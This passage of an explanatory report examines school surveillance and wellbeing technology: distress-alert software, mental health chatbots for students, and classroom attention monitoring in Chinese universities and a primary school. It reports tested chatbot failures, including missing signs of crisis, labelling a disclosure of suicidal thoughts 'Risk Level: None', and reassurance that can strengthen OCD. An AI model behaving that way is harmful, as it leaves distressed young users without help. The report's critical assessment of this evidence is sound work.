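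WHYY cites a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, in which 44% of teachers knew of a student the police had contacted because of flagged activity. This suggests that police contact extends beyond a few notorious cases, but the figure doesn't show what share of students or alerts it affects.

Alerts can also reveal a student's sexuality or gender identity. Vancouver's schools accidentally gave the reporters almost 3,500 unredacted student documents, because anyone with a link could open Gaggle's screenshots without a password. The screenshots had potentially outed at least six students to school officials. Gaggle now requires a login after 72 hours, but leaves the links open until then so that staff can respond quickly from their phones. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that a self-harm alert had led to a student being outed to an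 unsupportive family. Most staff surveyed during Durham's trial had found Gaggle helpful, but the board voted in 2023 to stop using it, partly because it risked outing students. Gaggle announced that year that it would no longer flag words such as "gay" and "lesbian".

Surveys suggest that these harms fall unevenly, although they measure them loosely. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's 2024 survey, as The Pitch reports it:

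- 55% of LGBTQ students said that they or someone they knew had got into trouble over flagged activity, compared with 41% of other students.
- 18% of LGBTQ students said that the software had outed them or someone they knew.
- 33% of students with a formal plan for a disability said that they had got into trouble for how they responded to staff after a flag, compared with 27% of other students.

Because the question included the words "or someone they knew", the share of LGBTQ students whom software has outed could be much smaller than 18%. If software outs one student in a school of 100 and 17 others know about it, 18% of students could truthfully answer yes.

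The evidence on race is less direct. The Pitch cites an American Civil Liberties Union report, which found that algorithms are worse at interpreting Black dialects and that tools for detecting hate speech disproportionately flag posts by Black students. It's reasonable to expect the same from school software, but none of the district records above breaks down false alerts by race.

There is a stronger case that monitoring falls more heavily on poorer students. Of the 14 companies that O'Daffer and colleagues examined, 13 monitor school-issued devices and only five monitor any activity on students' own computers. A student with her own laptop and a personal account can search for advice about depression without the school's knowledge, but a student who has only a school Chromebook can't. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, gave the same warning in a report described in *Privacy Group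 Cautions Schools on Technology That Flags Children at Risk* (Herold, 2021). If alerts do save lives, though, students with their own laptops get less of that protection.

### Does one missed suicide outweigh the false alarms?

Anne Costello, a school board member in Lawrence, defended Gaggle by saying, "Sometimes you have to look at the trade for the greater good." Her district says the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Most students recover from an awkward conversation with the principal, whereas a death is permanent. After a suicide, a school may also have to explain why it turned down a product that could have caught the warning signs. Some counsellors welcome false alarms as a chance to meet students they don't know.

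The argument is strong if each correct alert saves a life, but few do. The earlier crisis example had 16 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. Suppose that 2% of the correctly flagged students would have died without help and that the school's response prevents a quarter of those deaths. The school would then need 200 correct alerts to prevent one death, and would also receive about 1,250 false ones. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

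Many parents would accept even that trade if each false alarm meant 20 minutes with a kind counsellor, or about 417 hours in total, but they might not if it meant a police visit or a forced stay in hospital. Polk County had about one involuntary hospitalisation for every seven alerts. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, says that many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic rather than helpful. Even a correct alert could do harm if a bad response makes the student less willing to ask for help next time.

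The benefit also depends on whether anyone is available to help. According to GoGuardian's own press release, over half of public schools report too little mental health staff or funding. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the RAND report, told Bryan and Lurye that without enough counsellors, "issuing more alerts is not actually going to improve suicide prevention". The educational psychologist Keith Herman says rural Missouri often has too few mental health providers to refer students to.

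Vancouver paid $328,036 for three years of Gaggle, about the cost of employing one extra counsellor. That is only about $5 per student per year, and one counsellor could not monitor some 22,000 students. But the software doesn't talk to the students it flags. Half an hour with each of the 2,200 students flagged in a year would take 1,100 hours, most of a counsellor's working year. A district that buys the software instead of hiring the counsellor may have no one to talk to them.

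Schools can also find students at risk by asking them directly. Herman and his colleagues developed a system that surveys students and sets out how the school should support those who need help. A survey will miss students who hide their distress, and it can't detect a crisis that begins overnight. But it can find problems much earlier, and it doesn't require anyone to read students' private writing.

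The case for automated alerts is strongest when they are limited to signs of imminent suicide, a trained person reviews them, and a counsellor or parent responds. It is much weaker for flagging violent short stories, crude jokes or essays about mental health, where false alarms are common and the response is more likely to be disciplinary.

### How to find out whether alerts prevent harm

A randomised trial could start with districts that already plan to buy the software. Researchers would randomly assign some to begin this year and the others to begin in two years, and compare the two groups in the meantime. The delay would not deprive any district of something known to work. A third group could spend the same amount on counsellors and student surveys, since almost any programme would look good compared with doing nothing.

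Suicide is too rare to be the main outcome of a trial like this unless the trial is enormous. If 10 per 100,000 students die by suicide each year, detecting a fall of 26.4% with 80% probability would take about two million students in each group for a year, or 400,000 for five years. Allowing for differences between districts would raise those numbers. Gaggle's customers alone have enough students, but the company would have to cooperate. A smaller trial could measure suicide attempts and hospital treatment for self-harm. Those figures should come from hospital records and anonymous surveys, because closer monitoring will find more self-harm even if the true amount stays the same.

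The trial should also count police visits, involuntary hospitalisations, punishments and cases of students being outed, with separate figures by race, disability, sexuality and access to a private device. To estimate how many distressed students the software misses, clinicians could interview a random sample of students who triggered no alert, and offer help to any who need it. Schools could follow RAND's recommendation now and record what happens after each alert.

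Studies without randomisation could also be more convincing than the Beacon study. Becker's Behavioral Health's *988 lifeline tied to 11% drop in youth suicide deaths* describes a study of 988, the American suicide and crisis line, that included outcomes the line should have affected less or not at all. Suicides fell by only 4.5% among people aged 65 and over, and deaths from cancer didn't fall. Researchers could similarly check whether suicides among older adults fell in the same 65 counties as in the Beacon study. If they did, something other than school software was probably reducing suicides.

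Even a large estimated effect can be inconclusive when deaths are few. *Reduction in suicides and suicide attempts following implementation of AI-based video surveillance* compared Stockholm metro stations that had automated camera alarms with stations that did not. After installation, there were no suicides at the stations with alarms and six at the others. The estimated reduction was about 70%, but it was not statistically significant. A single school district, with perhaps one or two student suicides a year, is unlikely to be able to tell from its own data whether its alerts save lives.

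## Do chatbots and other automated wellbeing support help students?

Chatbots have modestly reduced depression and anxiety among university students over a few weeks or months, compared with a waiting list or something to read. The evidence for schoolchildren is much weaker. Researchers have not shown that a sophisticated chatbot helps students more than a very simple one.

Unlike a distress alert, which depends on an adult to respond, a chatbot replies to the student directly. Many students already use chatbots for mental health support. A University of Bath study found that students with the lowest wellbeing were more likely to rely on them, according to Times Higher Education's *One in four students turn to AI chatbots for mental health help* (2026). Sandle's *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (2026) reports that only about 3% of adolescents surveyed in England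 had turned to chatbots for such support. The difference may be due to age or question wording.

Ateev Mehrotra, a Brown University researcher quoted in Shasta Scout's *‘I’m listening hard’*, says that the number of adolescents using chatbots for emotional support rose by half in less than a year, and that most tell nobody. So if a school doesn't offer a chatbot, some students will use ChatGPT instead.

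### How a school chatbot works

Alongside, an American product for grades 4 to 12 (about ages 9 to 18), is available in about 200 schools in 19 states, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026). Students type to a cartoon llama named Kiwi. Some of Kiwi's replies are rule-based, chosen by the program from messages that people wrote in advance. Others are generative, composed by a large language model. Rule-based replies can't give advice that their writers never approved, but they often miss the point. A language model can respond to almost anything, so its mistakes are harder to predict.

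*The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* (Cohen, Rapoport and colleagues, 2025) describes the version of Alongside that schools used in early 2024, which had a chatbot called Kiwi and more than 120 short lessons on skills. If a student types that she has fallen out with a friend, Kiwi offers a lesson on a relevant skill. It expresses sympathy, explains how the skill could help, gives an example, has her apply it to her own friendship and later asks how it went. In that version, a language model generated sympathetic sentences such as "I understand it must be hard to feel so alone". The company says that clinicians write all of Kiwi's prompts. It doesn't present Kiwi as therapy, and the chat closes if a student sends more than 60 messages in three hours.

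A separate model scans everything students type for signs of self-harm, suicide, violence or abuse. When it flags a message, the chatbot asks the student whether she is at risk of serious harm. If she says yes, it asks what is happening and how severe it is, gives her the number of a crisis line and helps her write a safety plan. Meanwhile, the software emails and texts school staff. If she says no, a clinician at the company reviews the chat within 24 hours, so a student who denies a real crisis could wait a day for help.

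According to Common Sense Media, the school counsellor sees the student's answers to these crisis questions but not the earlier conversation. Other chats stay confidential unless the student chooses to share them. That may encourage students to be open, but it also leaves the counsellor with little context for the crisis.

Common Sense Media's researchers tested Alongside's system by posing as students aged 8, 11 and 15. In simulated crises, a person phoned the supposed student's guardian and notified the school within 15 minutes of the first disclosure. But the software labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None", so a busy counsellor might well have ignored it. Elsa Friis, Alongside's director of product and clinical care, says in CNBC's *Some AI mental health apps are harmful for kids, says report* that the company has since implemented the recommendations.

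Students who use Sonar, another school service, text with trained human coaches, while AI suggests replies and flags concerns. At busy times, a coach handles about 15 active conversations an hour on average, and sometimes 30 or more. Common Sense Media rated Sonar the safest of the products it scored, but warned that coaches might start approving suggested replies without much thought. That worry seems reasonable, since a coach with 30 conversations an hour has an average of two minutes for each.

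### Trials with university students

The best-known early trial tested Woebot, a rule-based chatbot that teaches cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which people learn to question unhelpful thoughts and change what they do. Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017), in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*, randomly assigned 70 people aged 18 to 28 to either two weeks of Woebot or an e-book. Depression fell 0.44 standard deviations more with Woebot than with the e-book, but anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups. Woebot's maker took part in the research.

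A later trial compared four weeks of Woebot with a clinician-led CBT group. The review *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* describes Woebot as no worse at reducing depression, but notes that the trial reported no significance tests, so the trial is weak support for replacing a clinician.

*Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) pooled the randomised trials with university students that reported comparable results. The table shows effects in standard deviations, and a negative effect means that students given the chatbot being tested had fewer symptoms.

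| Compared with | Outcome | Trials | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting list or low-intensity support | Depression | 3 | −0.41 | −0.56 to −0.27 |
| Waiting list or low-intensity support | Anxiety | 4 | −0.44 | −0.60 to −0.27 |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot | Depression | 2 | 0.17 | −0.58 to 0.91 |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot | Anxiety | 2 | 0.19 | −0.56 to 0.94 |

An effect of −0.41 would leave the average student with a chatbot less depressed than about 66% of students without one. This benefit would be worthwhile if it lasted, but Shao and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as low. Students knew whether they had a chatbot and rated their own symptoms, so hope and novelty could explain some of the improvement.

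The comparison with ELIZA solves part of that problem, because both groups had something to talk to. ELIZA dates from the 1960s and mostly turns a person's own words into questions. MYLO, the newer chatbot in these two trials, did no better, but the confidence intervals are wide enough to include both a large benefit and a large disadvantage. MYLO is also rule-based, so the trials don't show that a current language model is no better than ELIZA.

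The averages in the first two rows also combine different technologies. The three depression trials tested a rule-based chatbot, a generative chatbot and a hybrid. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a meta-analysis covering adolescents and young adults, found the most consistent effects for chatbots that select prewritten replies. Generative chatbots showed promise, but their effects varied more.

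The generative chatbot in Shao and colleagues' analysis is Kai, which students use through WhatsApp or iMessage. In *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (2026), Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 977 distressed Israeli students to 12 weeks of Kai, 12 weekly group therapy sessions or a waiting list. The table gives their average anxiety on a scale from 0 to 21.

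| Group | Start | After 12 weeks | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | 6.18 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | 8.53 |
| Waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 | 8.78 |

Kai's users improved by 0.91 points while students on the waiting list got worse by 1.16, a gap of about two points, more than half of it due to the waiting list's decline. The trial began in April 2025, two months before Israel's war with Iran, so Kai may have done more to protect students during a stressful period than to treat an existing problem. That would still be useful, but students might not see the same benefit in a calmer year.

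Oddly, anxiety rose as much in group therapy as on the waiting list. A psychologist led the sessions, but each group had about 20 people, which leaves little time for each person. Kai therefore did better on anxiety than a rather weak form of human help. On depression, it did better than the waiting list but not reliably better than group therapy.

Shoshani and colleagues excluded students who were acutely suicidal, psychotic or already in treatment, so the trial doesn't show how well Kai works for them. Only 64% of participants completed the three-month follow-up. Anat Shoshani, who led the research, is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai, according to HCPLive. An independent assistant ran the randomisation, but I would want a trial by researchers with no connection to the company before a university relied on these figures.

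Studies of older age groups can't replace the missing evidence on students. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that Therabot, a generative chatbot, reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and disordered eating more than a waiting list did. The trial was not aimed at students, and a program that helps a 35-year-old could be a poor fit for a 12-year-old.

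### The evidence for schoolchildren

Cohen and colleagues followed 10- to 18-year-old users of Alongside at five schools in Texas and New Mexico. Some of the researchers worked for the company behind Alongside, and the study had no control group. Of the 2,804 students who signed in, 1,114 agreed to share their data and completed the first questionnaire. The main analysis covered only 43 students after one month and 85 after three, because most of the others didn't complete a later questionnaire or hadn't finished a chat beyond the introductory session.

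Average distress, on a scale from 0 to 40, fell from 14.3 to 12.4 in the first month. Over three months it fell from 14.7 to 14.1, a change that could easily be due to chance. Ten of the 85 students had clearly improved by then, nine had clearly worsened and 66 had not changed much. Hopelessness fell over the three months, but depression, anxiety and loneliness did not change significantly.

Cohen and colleagues also looked separately at the 42 students who were most distressed at the start, and found that their scores fell by 3.2 points over three months. Since the overall average fell by only 0.6 points, the other 43 students must have got worse by about 1.9 points on average. Both changes would be expected if Alongside did nothing, because people who score unusually high or low on one day tend to score closer to the average the next time.

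The simplest explanation may be that the students hardly used Alongside. They spent an average of 18 minutes chatting over three months, and those who had more chats didn't improve more. A controlled trial might find a benefit among students who use it more, but it would have to assign schools or students at random, because students who choose to use a wellbeing app frequently may differ from the rest in other ways.

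### Does it help to time support with a detector?

Other products use a watch or laptop to estimate when a student is stressed, then prompt her to breathe slowly or take a break without her having to type anything. A breathing exercise should be more useful when she is panicking about an exam than when she is calm. To test this, researchers would have to send the same prompts both when the software detects stress and at random times, as in the best experiments on tutors.

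Trials of this kind with students are scarce, and none of the chatbot trials above made this comparison. Kai's software includes emotion detection, but the researchers did not switch it off for some students to test whether it made a difference. Kai also sent exercises every morning and evening, and students could write to it whenever they wanted. Students who can ask for help when they feel stressed may gain little from a sensor that estimates when they need it.

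Research on young doctors offers some support for timing messages to when people feel low. NeCamp, Sen and colleagues (2020) randomly varied the messages that 1,565 American medical interns received each week for six months. Messages helped the interns' mood more after weeks when it had been low. But the researchers identified those weeks from the interns' daily ratings of their own mood, so the result supports asking people how they feel at least as much as it supports using sensors.

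Wearable stress detectors would also send many prompts at the wrong time, because they often register movement as stress and students are calm for most of the school day. Students will probably turn off a watch that keeps prompting them to take deep breaths when nothing is wrong.

### How support can do harm

A chatbot's most serious failure is to miss a crisis. In early 2026, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford tested five mental health apps in more than 3,100 exchanges. They rated the consumer version of Wysa, which has over 6 million users, an unacceptable risk for teenagers, but did not test the separate version that Wysa sells to schools. Common Sense Media (2025) had earlier found that general-purpose chatbots missed signs of illness spread over several messages and gave general advice when they should have referred the teenager to a professional.

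These tests used fictional teenagers, so they show how chatbots can fail but not how often real students come to harm. The institute that ran the 2026 tests receives money from the AI industry, including makers of some products it assesses, though it says companies have no influence over its ratings.

Supportive replies from a chatbot can also make some conditions worse. A student with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) might ask whether touching a door handle could make her ill. A reassuring answer calms her for a few minutes, then the doubt comes back and she asks again. Treatment for OCD helps her tolerate the doubt without reassurance until it fades. A chatbot that reassures her at any hour can strengthen the habit of seeking reassurance, which treatment is meant to break. Similarly, a student with social anxiety who complains to a chatbot about a friend may be avoiding a conversation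 she needs to have with that friend.

It is harder to say whether chatbots make students dependent. In the Kai trial, the loneliest students spent about 124 minutes a week with the chatbot, compared with 61 for the least lonely. The loneliest students also improved more, so heavy use is not in itself a bad sign. But the trial did not include loneliness as an outcome, so its results can't show whether students saw less of other people even as they felt less anxious.

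Surveys have not established whether chatbots displace human help. Sandle reports that AI seems to supplement other sources of support for English adolescents rather than replace them. The association in the title of Langreo's *Students Who Turn to AI for Emotional Support Report Worse Mental Health* (2026) could arise because chatbots harm students or because unhappy students have more reason to seek support.

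Students who rely on an app can also lose it suddenly. Two of the five apps that Common Sense Media tested, Earkick and Youper, disappeared from app stores in April 2026. They had a reported total of more than 3 million users, who got no warning and no referral to other care.

School wellbeing programmes don't always help students, and some trials have found signs of harm. In MYRIAD, a British trial published in 2022, Kuyken, Ball and colleagues tested mindfulness lessons with more than 8,000 pupils, mostly aged 11 to 13, in 84 schools. A year later, pupils who had taken the lessons were no better off in wellbeing or risk of depression than pupils at other schools. They did slightly worse on a few secondary measures, including hyperactivity and symptoms of panic. In Australia, Harvey, White and colleagues (2023) tested an eight-week course in managing emotions with about 1,000 teenagers.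 Straight afterwards, those who had taken the course reported more depression and anxiety than those in ordinary lessons.

Students can ignore a chatbot more easily than a mindfulness lesson. But Alongside's content includes mindfulness, and the company recommends that teachers introduce the product to whole classes, including pupils who have nothing wrong with them. MYRIAD is a good reason to demand a controlled trial before assuming that such a programme does no harm.

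The lessons may have produced these results by leading some pupils to pay more attention to bad feelings. The psychologists Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews have suggested that mental health campaigns can encourage young people to interpret ordinary distress as a disorder. A stress detector might do this more directly, by labelling an individual student as stressed. If her heart is beating faster only because she climbed the stairs, the alert could make her worry about a heartbeat she hadn't noticed. The student trials described here did not test for this effect. Researchers could easily do so by showing some students their stress scores and hiding them from others.

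### Where counsellors are scarce

The best argument for chatbots is that many students have nobody else to talk to. American schools had one counsellor for every 385 students in 2022–23, according to The Hechinger Report, whereas the profession recommends one for every 250. A counsellor who spent 15 hours a week seeing students individually, for 36 weeks, would have about 84 minutes a year for each of 385 students, but most of that time would go to the few with the worst problems. A student who is upset about a friendship at 11 p.m. gets no help from a school counsellor, and Kiwi could at least offer her something to try.

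Friis argues, KQED reports, that a couple of five-minute chats with Kiwi could replace days or even weeks of conversations with an overstretched counsellor. Ryan McBain, a researcher at RAND, replies that nobody yet knows whether such chatbots do better or worse than a person. For a school with no counsellor to spare, it may be more relevant to compare chatbots with a waiting list, since its students would otherwise be in a similar position. Students have done better with chatbots than on waiting lists, at least at university level.

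The argument still assumes that the results for university students apply to younger ones, and the Alongside study gives little reason to believe they do. It also assumes that the advice is sound. Powell's *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* (2026) describes a hope that AI could make up for the shortage of clinicians, provided its advice is sound.

Most importantly, the case for chatbots, like the case for distress alerts, depends on somebody being available when the software finds a student in serious trouble. Sonar says that it has referred 33% of its users for additional support. At that rate, a school with 200 users would need someone to see about 66 of them. Common Sense Media attributes the better ratings of Alongside and Sonar to the people who support their users, since the AI in school products makes the same kinds of mistakes as the AI in consumer apps. A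 school that buys a chatbot because it has no counsellors may therefore lack the people who make the product reasonably safe.

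## What does continuous monitoring do to students, and can they consent to it?

In autumn 2026, Nanjing University told students that it would use newly refitted "smart classrooms" to record attendance for a week. A screenshot from a classroom monitoring system then spread online. According to China Digital Times' *Translations* (2026), the screenshot showed three views of a lecture hall above a row of figures: 159 students expected, 95 present, 70 late and a "heads-up rate" of 92.63%.

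Universities use the heads-up rate, the share of students in the room who are looking up, as a measure of attention. Here, 88 of the 95 students present were looking up. The lateness figure is harder to interpret. Only 64 students were missing, so either most of those present had arrived late or the software counted absent students as late. A student who wanted to dispute her record would need to know which.

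*南京大学回应“智慧教室”争议* (王, 2026), an article from the Chinese news site The Paper, reports that the refit covered 113 classrooms and cost more than 31 million yuan. *南大智慧教室不采集人脸，“以学生为本”别等花完3152万元才说* (时代周报, 2026), a newspaper commentary, reports that the university bought 115 media units with built-in software for recognising faces and calculating heads-up rates. The units cost 7,000 yuan each, or about 805,000 yuan in total, which is under 3% of the contract. Some other items could also detect faces, but most of the money probably did not go towards monitoring. Monitoring therefore added little to the price of a system that also lets students replay lectures, and students who want the recordings get the monitoring too.

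Students told reporters that the university had not asked for their consent. They worried that the university and its technology suppliers would hold their facial data, and some disliked the counting of raised heads even without face recognition. One teacher had warned a class that the recorded attendance would directly affect their marks and might cancel their exam results. Ye Kefei, a blogger whose article China Digital Times translated, objected that looking up doesn't show that a student is listening.

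In its reply on 4 November, the university denied that attendance would affect marks (南京大学, 2026). It said the system did not collect or recognise faces "without authorisation", and that it no longer counted heads-up rates because students now learn in more varied ways. It also said the screenshot came from an online inspection at its Suzhou campus in May, so the figures do not describe the new classrooms.

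The university's denial that it uses face recognition is plausible, because software can count 95 people without identifying them. But the university did not explain who could authorise face recognition or how long it keeps recordings. 时代周报 points out that the equipment is still in the rooms and that no document establishes who controls it.

The business news outlet Caixin (财新网, 2026) reports in *南京大学AI统计课堂“抬头率”争议* that several other universities already use AI to record attendance, heads-up rates and how full the front rows are. 何 (2026), in *壹快评｜大学课堂，“抬头”何须靠监控*, names Jiangnan, Heilongjiang, Wenzhou and Northeast Forestry universities as users of similar systems.

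Universities vary widely in how they use the figures. *只有聊到交友、恋爱的话题，学生才会抬起头* (2026), in 中国新闻周刊 (China News Weekly), describes a university in Shaanxi that has cameras in every multimedia classroom but keeps the figures out of students' grades and teachers' promotions. At Wuhan University's School of Urban Design, attendance and heads-up rates make up 30% of the overall score for classroom teaching, apart from major teaching achievements. Teachers who finish in the university's bottom ten twice in a row can't lead a course the next term. Human inspectors collected such figures before AI, but they visit only occasionally, while a camera can count heads in every lesson.

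### Attention headbands in a primary school

An earlier dispute in China involved much younger students. In 2019 a primary school in Jinhua, Zhejiang province, tried EEG headbands made by BrainCo. Software estimated each child's attention from the electrical signals. A light on the child's forehead turned red for concentration and blue for distraction, so classmates as well as the teacher could see the result.

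In a video report by The Wall Street Journal that year, teachers said pupils paid more attention with the headbands on. One boy said his parents punished him for low scores. Theodore Zanto, a neuroscientist at the University of California, San Francisco, warned that fidgeting or a badly placed electrode could distort the signal. A child could therefore be punished for a low score caused by a measurement error.

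Pictures of the class spread on Chinese social media that October, and the local education bureau told the school to stop using the headbands. The teachers' impressions are weak evidence that the headbands helped students learn, because students wearing lights on their foreheads have a good reason to look attentive.

### How people behave when they know someone is watching

Universities face the same problem when they count raised heads. 何 mentions a university that claims its system increased attendance by 16% and students' attention by 14%. The rise in attendance may well be real, but the rise in attention means little if the university measured it by whether students looked up. Suppose 50 of 100 students look up before the cameras are installed, and afterwards seven more look up instead of taking notes. Measured attention rises by 14%, even though nobody is listening more closely and those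 seven students have worse notes.

马 (2026), in *公众为何对“大学抬头率”这么敏感*, describes a 2025 magazine investigation in which students were ordered to look up no matter what, because cameras were filming. 毛 (2026), in *创新谈丨建智慧教室要把“智慧”用对地方*, a commentary in Science and Technology Daily, warns that teachers may also start to perform for the algorithm instead of getting students to think.

An experiment by the psychologists Evan Risko and Alan Kingstone (2011) suggests that a sensor can change the behaviour it measures. People left in a room with a swimsuit calendar looked at it less if they were wearing an eye tracker. In later work with colleagues, the effect faded after about ten minutes but came back when the researchers reminded people of the device. Students may therefore forget about a camera, but a dashboard or a warning from a teacher would keep reminding them.

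A detector that was accurate in a study may stop working once marks depend on its output. Researchers usually train and test detectors on people who lose nothing if the software classifies them as bored, but students whose marks are at stake have a reason to hide boredom.

Monitoring can also affect what students write and search for. In 2021, the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology surveyed about 400 American high-school students about monitoring software. 58% agreed that they did not share their true thoughts or ideas because they knew someone was monitoring them online, and 80% said they were more careful about what they searched for. Schools want some of that care, such as not looking for games during lessons, but students may also avoid searching for information about depression or sexuality. The survey relied on students' own reports and did not measure how much their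 behaviour changed.

The Nanjing system raises the same concern about speech. China Digital Times reports that it can flag "sensitive words" in classroom discussions and record whether the instructor is standing, sitting or walking around. A politics student with an unpopular argument might reasonably keep quiet, and so might the teacher.

The best evidence on stress comes from workplaces. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) pooled 70 samples of employees and found that electronic monitoring was associated with slightly more stress (a correlation of 0.11) and slightly lower job satisfaction (−0.10). It had almost no relation to performance (−0.01). These averages may hide large differences between kinds of monitoring, but they give schools little reason to expect that monitoring students more closely will make them work better.

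Anxious students may suffer more than the average suggests, which would be a problem for software that uses a camera to find them. Woldeab and Brothen (2019) studied psychology students at the University of Minnesota who took exams with or without online proctoring, in which someone watches the student through a webcam. Students prone to test anxiety scored lower, especially when a proctor was watching.

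Students may also avoid asking for help if they don't know who will find out. Ford, Millstein and colleagues (1997) tested this by playing a recording of a doctor's appointment to 562 Californian high-school students. In the version played to some students, chosen at random, the doctor promised confidentiality. The promise raised the share willing to discuss sensitive subjects from 39% to 47%, and the share willing to come back from 53% to 67%. The students were only imagining the appointment, and the study did not test software. But a school that scans private writing for distress in effect withdraws that promise, and some students will respond by writing less. The software would then miss those students, so it could appear to be finding most of the distress when it was causing some students to hide theirs.

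The effect on trust seems to depend on the purpose of the monitoring. Lindstrom Johnson, Bottiani and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 50,000 students in 98 American middle and high schools with ordinary security cameras. Students tended to feel less safe and less supported in schools with more indoor cameras, while outdoor cameras tended to go with more positive views. Schools with more trouble may install more indoor cameras, so the cameras may not be the cause. Another plausible explanation is that students think outdoor cameras are meant to watch for intruders and indoor cameras are meant to watch students.

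### Students and teachers who welcome it

Many teachers have practical reasons to want some monitoring. A philosophy lecturer who spoke to 中国新闻周刊 under the pseudonym Liu Han teaches classes of 50 to 100. The electronic sign-in for one of his lessons showed three students missing, but an inspector who called the roll found ten absent. When the inspector asked why he hadn't checked, Liu said that repeated roll calls would take up teaching time. A reliable automatic count would have helped him.

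He is less impressed by attention scores. He estimates that only about 10% of his students look up throughout a lesson, and says that the best-loved teachers when he was a student did no better. His university's software can detect a student playing a game on a phone held sideways, but somebody still has to walk over and check. It can't detect whether a student with a laptop is taking notes. He thinks monitoring has some disciplinary effect, but worries that students who work only under supervision will stop when it ends.

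Other supporters want information about teaching rather than about individual students. 何 accepts that universities could use such data to assess a class as a whole, but objects to grading students on it. In EdTech Magazine's *AI as an Extra Set of Eyes* (2026), the American teacher and consultant Rachelle Dené Poth argues that AI observation can help teachers improve when they combine it with their own judgement. The magazine carries the branding of CDW, which sells technology to schools, so it is not a neutral source. But the argument is reasonable, because a teacher who learns that half the class stopped following at the same slide can change the slide without knowing which students were lost.

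Students can also welcome support that they find discreet. In a trial at a university in Ecuador, described below, students liked receiving encouraging messages when software detected stress. This is good evidence that they found the messages pleasant, but weaker evidence that other students would accept the monitoring that triggers them.

### Where the data goes

A school that promises in its privacy policy to delete video may still keep most of the useful information. A camera system turns video into measurements, uses the measurements to estimate attention, and combines the estimates into reports, and the school can delete any one of these without deleting the others.

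| Data | Example | Possible later use or harm |
|---|---|---|
| Raw recording | Video of a lecture | A leak exposes faces, voices and private conversations |
| Measurements | Angle of each head, every second | A supplier analyses them again to estimate a different state |
| Inferred state | "Distracted, 0.7" | A teacher remembers it when marking participation |
| Summary | 92.63% of heads up | Managers use it to rank teachers |
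| Trained model | Weights learned from students' data | A supplier reuses it in another product |

Student data can be reused without bad intentions. Nanjing University lists reusing teaching data among the aims of its new classrooms, and said attendance figures would support teaching reform. A teacher nevertheless told students the same figures would affect their marks. The university says the teacher was wrong, but the students had no way to check. According to 毛, some universities do tie such figures directly to students' grades and teachers' performance reviews.

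Reuse can also make errors more serious. If a school stores estimates that were meant only to trigger optional hints and adds them up over a term, a student whose note-taking the software mistakes for inattention could end up with a record of chronic inattention. Because the software makes the same mistake in every lesson, more data makes the wrong conclusion look better supported instead of correcting it.

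A wrong inference is still personal information, because it is about an identifiable student and can change how people treat her. In 2017, the European Union's top court took a similar view of an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam paper. If anything, a student needs to see and challenge a false record more than a true one. But inferred feelings are unusually hard to challenge, because she can't call a witness to prove that she wasn't bored, as she could to prove that she was in the room. Deleting the video quickly protects her privacy, but it also removes evidence she could use, such as footage showing that she was looking down at her notes.

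Sending data to suppliers also exposes it to theft. In December 2024 an attacker used a stolen login to copy data from PowerSchool, whose software holds records for many North American schools. Prosecutors said the theft affected about 60 million students. The company paid a ransom in return for a promise to delete the data, but in 2025 extortionists contacted school districts with samples of it. PowerSchool's software doesn't detect emotions, but a similar theft from a system that does could reveal which students had seemed anxious or withdrawn at age 12, and they couldn't change that information as they could a stolen password.

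### Can students refuse?

Consent means little unless a student understands what she is agreeing to and can refuse without losing anything important. Classroom monitoring often fails the second condition. A Nanjing student whose class is in one of the 113 rooms can avoid the camera only by missing class, and the camera records absences. 时代周报 asks how much a student's agreement means if the university spent the money assuming everyone would agree.

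A lecturer's power to award marks makes it harder for students to refuse monitoring, even when a form says that participation is voluntary. If a lecturer asks 30 students to switch on an attention tracker and 27 agree, the other three may worry that the lecturer will think they have something to hide. The lecturer may never hold it against them, but they can't know that when they decide. When the software is required, students lose even this choice, because they can't hand in their homework without accepting the terms.

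Opting out can also draw attention to students. If a school lets them sit outside the camera's view, everybody can see who has refused. If they sit among the others, the system has to identify their faces to ignore them, so they could still undergo the face recognition they refused. The school could avoid both problems by covering the camera for the whole class whenever anyone objects, but then one student decides for everyone, and classmates may pressure her.

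Parents usually decide for young children, but they are not always neutral. In Jinhua, parents could receive the scores, and one boy's parents used them to punish him. A seven-year-old can say whether she wants to wear the headband even if she can't assess a data-retention policy, so a school could ask the child as well as the parents and treat a refusal from either as final.

Bystanders rarely get a choice about being recorded. When a student uses a webcam and microphone at home, the software may also record her brother walking past or her mother on the phone. In a classroom, the teacher is a bystander too and, as an employee, may find it as hard to refuse as a student does.

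Consent is more credible when someone with no power over marks asks for it, monitoring is off by default, and the teacher can't find out who agreed. Students who refuse should get an equally good alternative, such as a short questionnaire or a button for requesting help. 马 argues that universities should ask students before installing the equipment, a step they often skip even when they follow every purchasing rule. Consulting students early would at least let them influence what the university buys, but a majority vote in favour would not mean that those who voted against had consented.

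### What privacy-preserving designs can and can't fix

Some developers hope to avoid these problems by keeping data on the student's own device. *Implementing federated learning for privacy-preserving emotion detection in educational environments* (Gutiérrez, Villegas-Ch and Luján-Mora, 2025) describes a test of this idea with 150 students in Ecuador (average age 21). The software worked through Moodle, a widely used platform for online courses. It estimated emotions from students' faces, voices and writing, sent them supportive messages, and gave teachers a dashboard.

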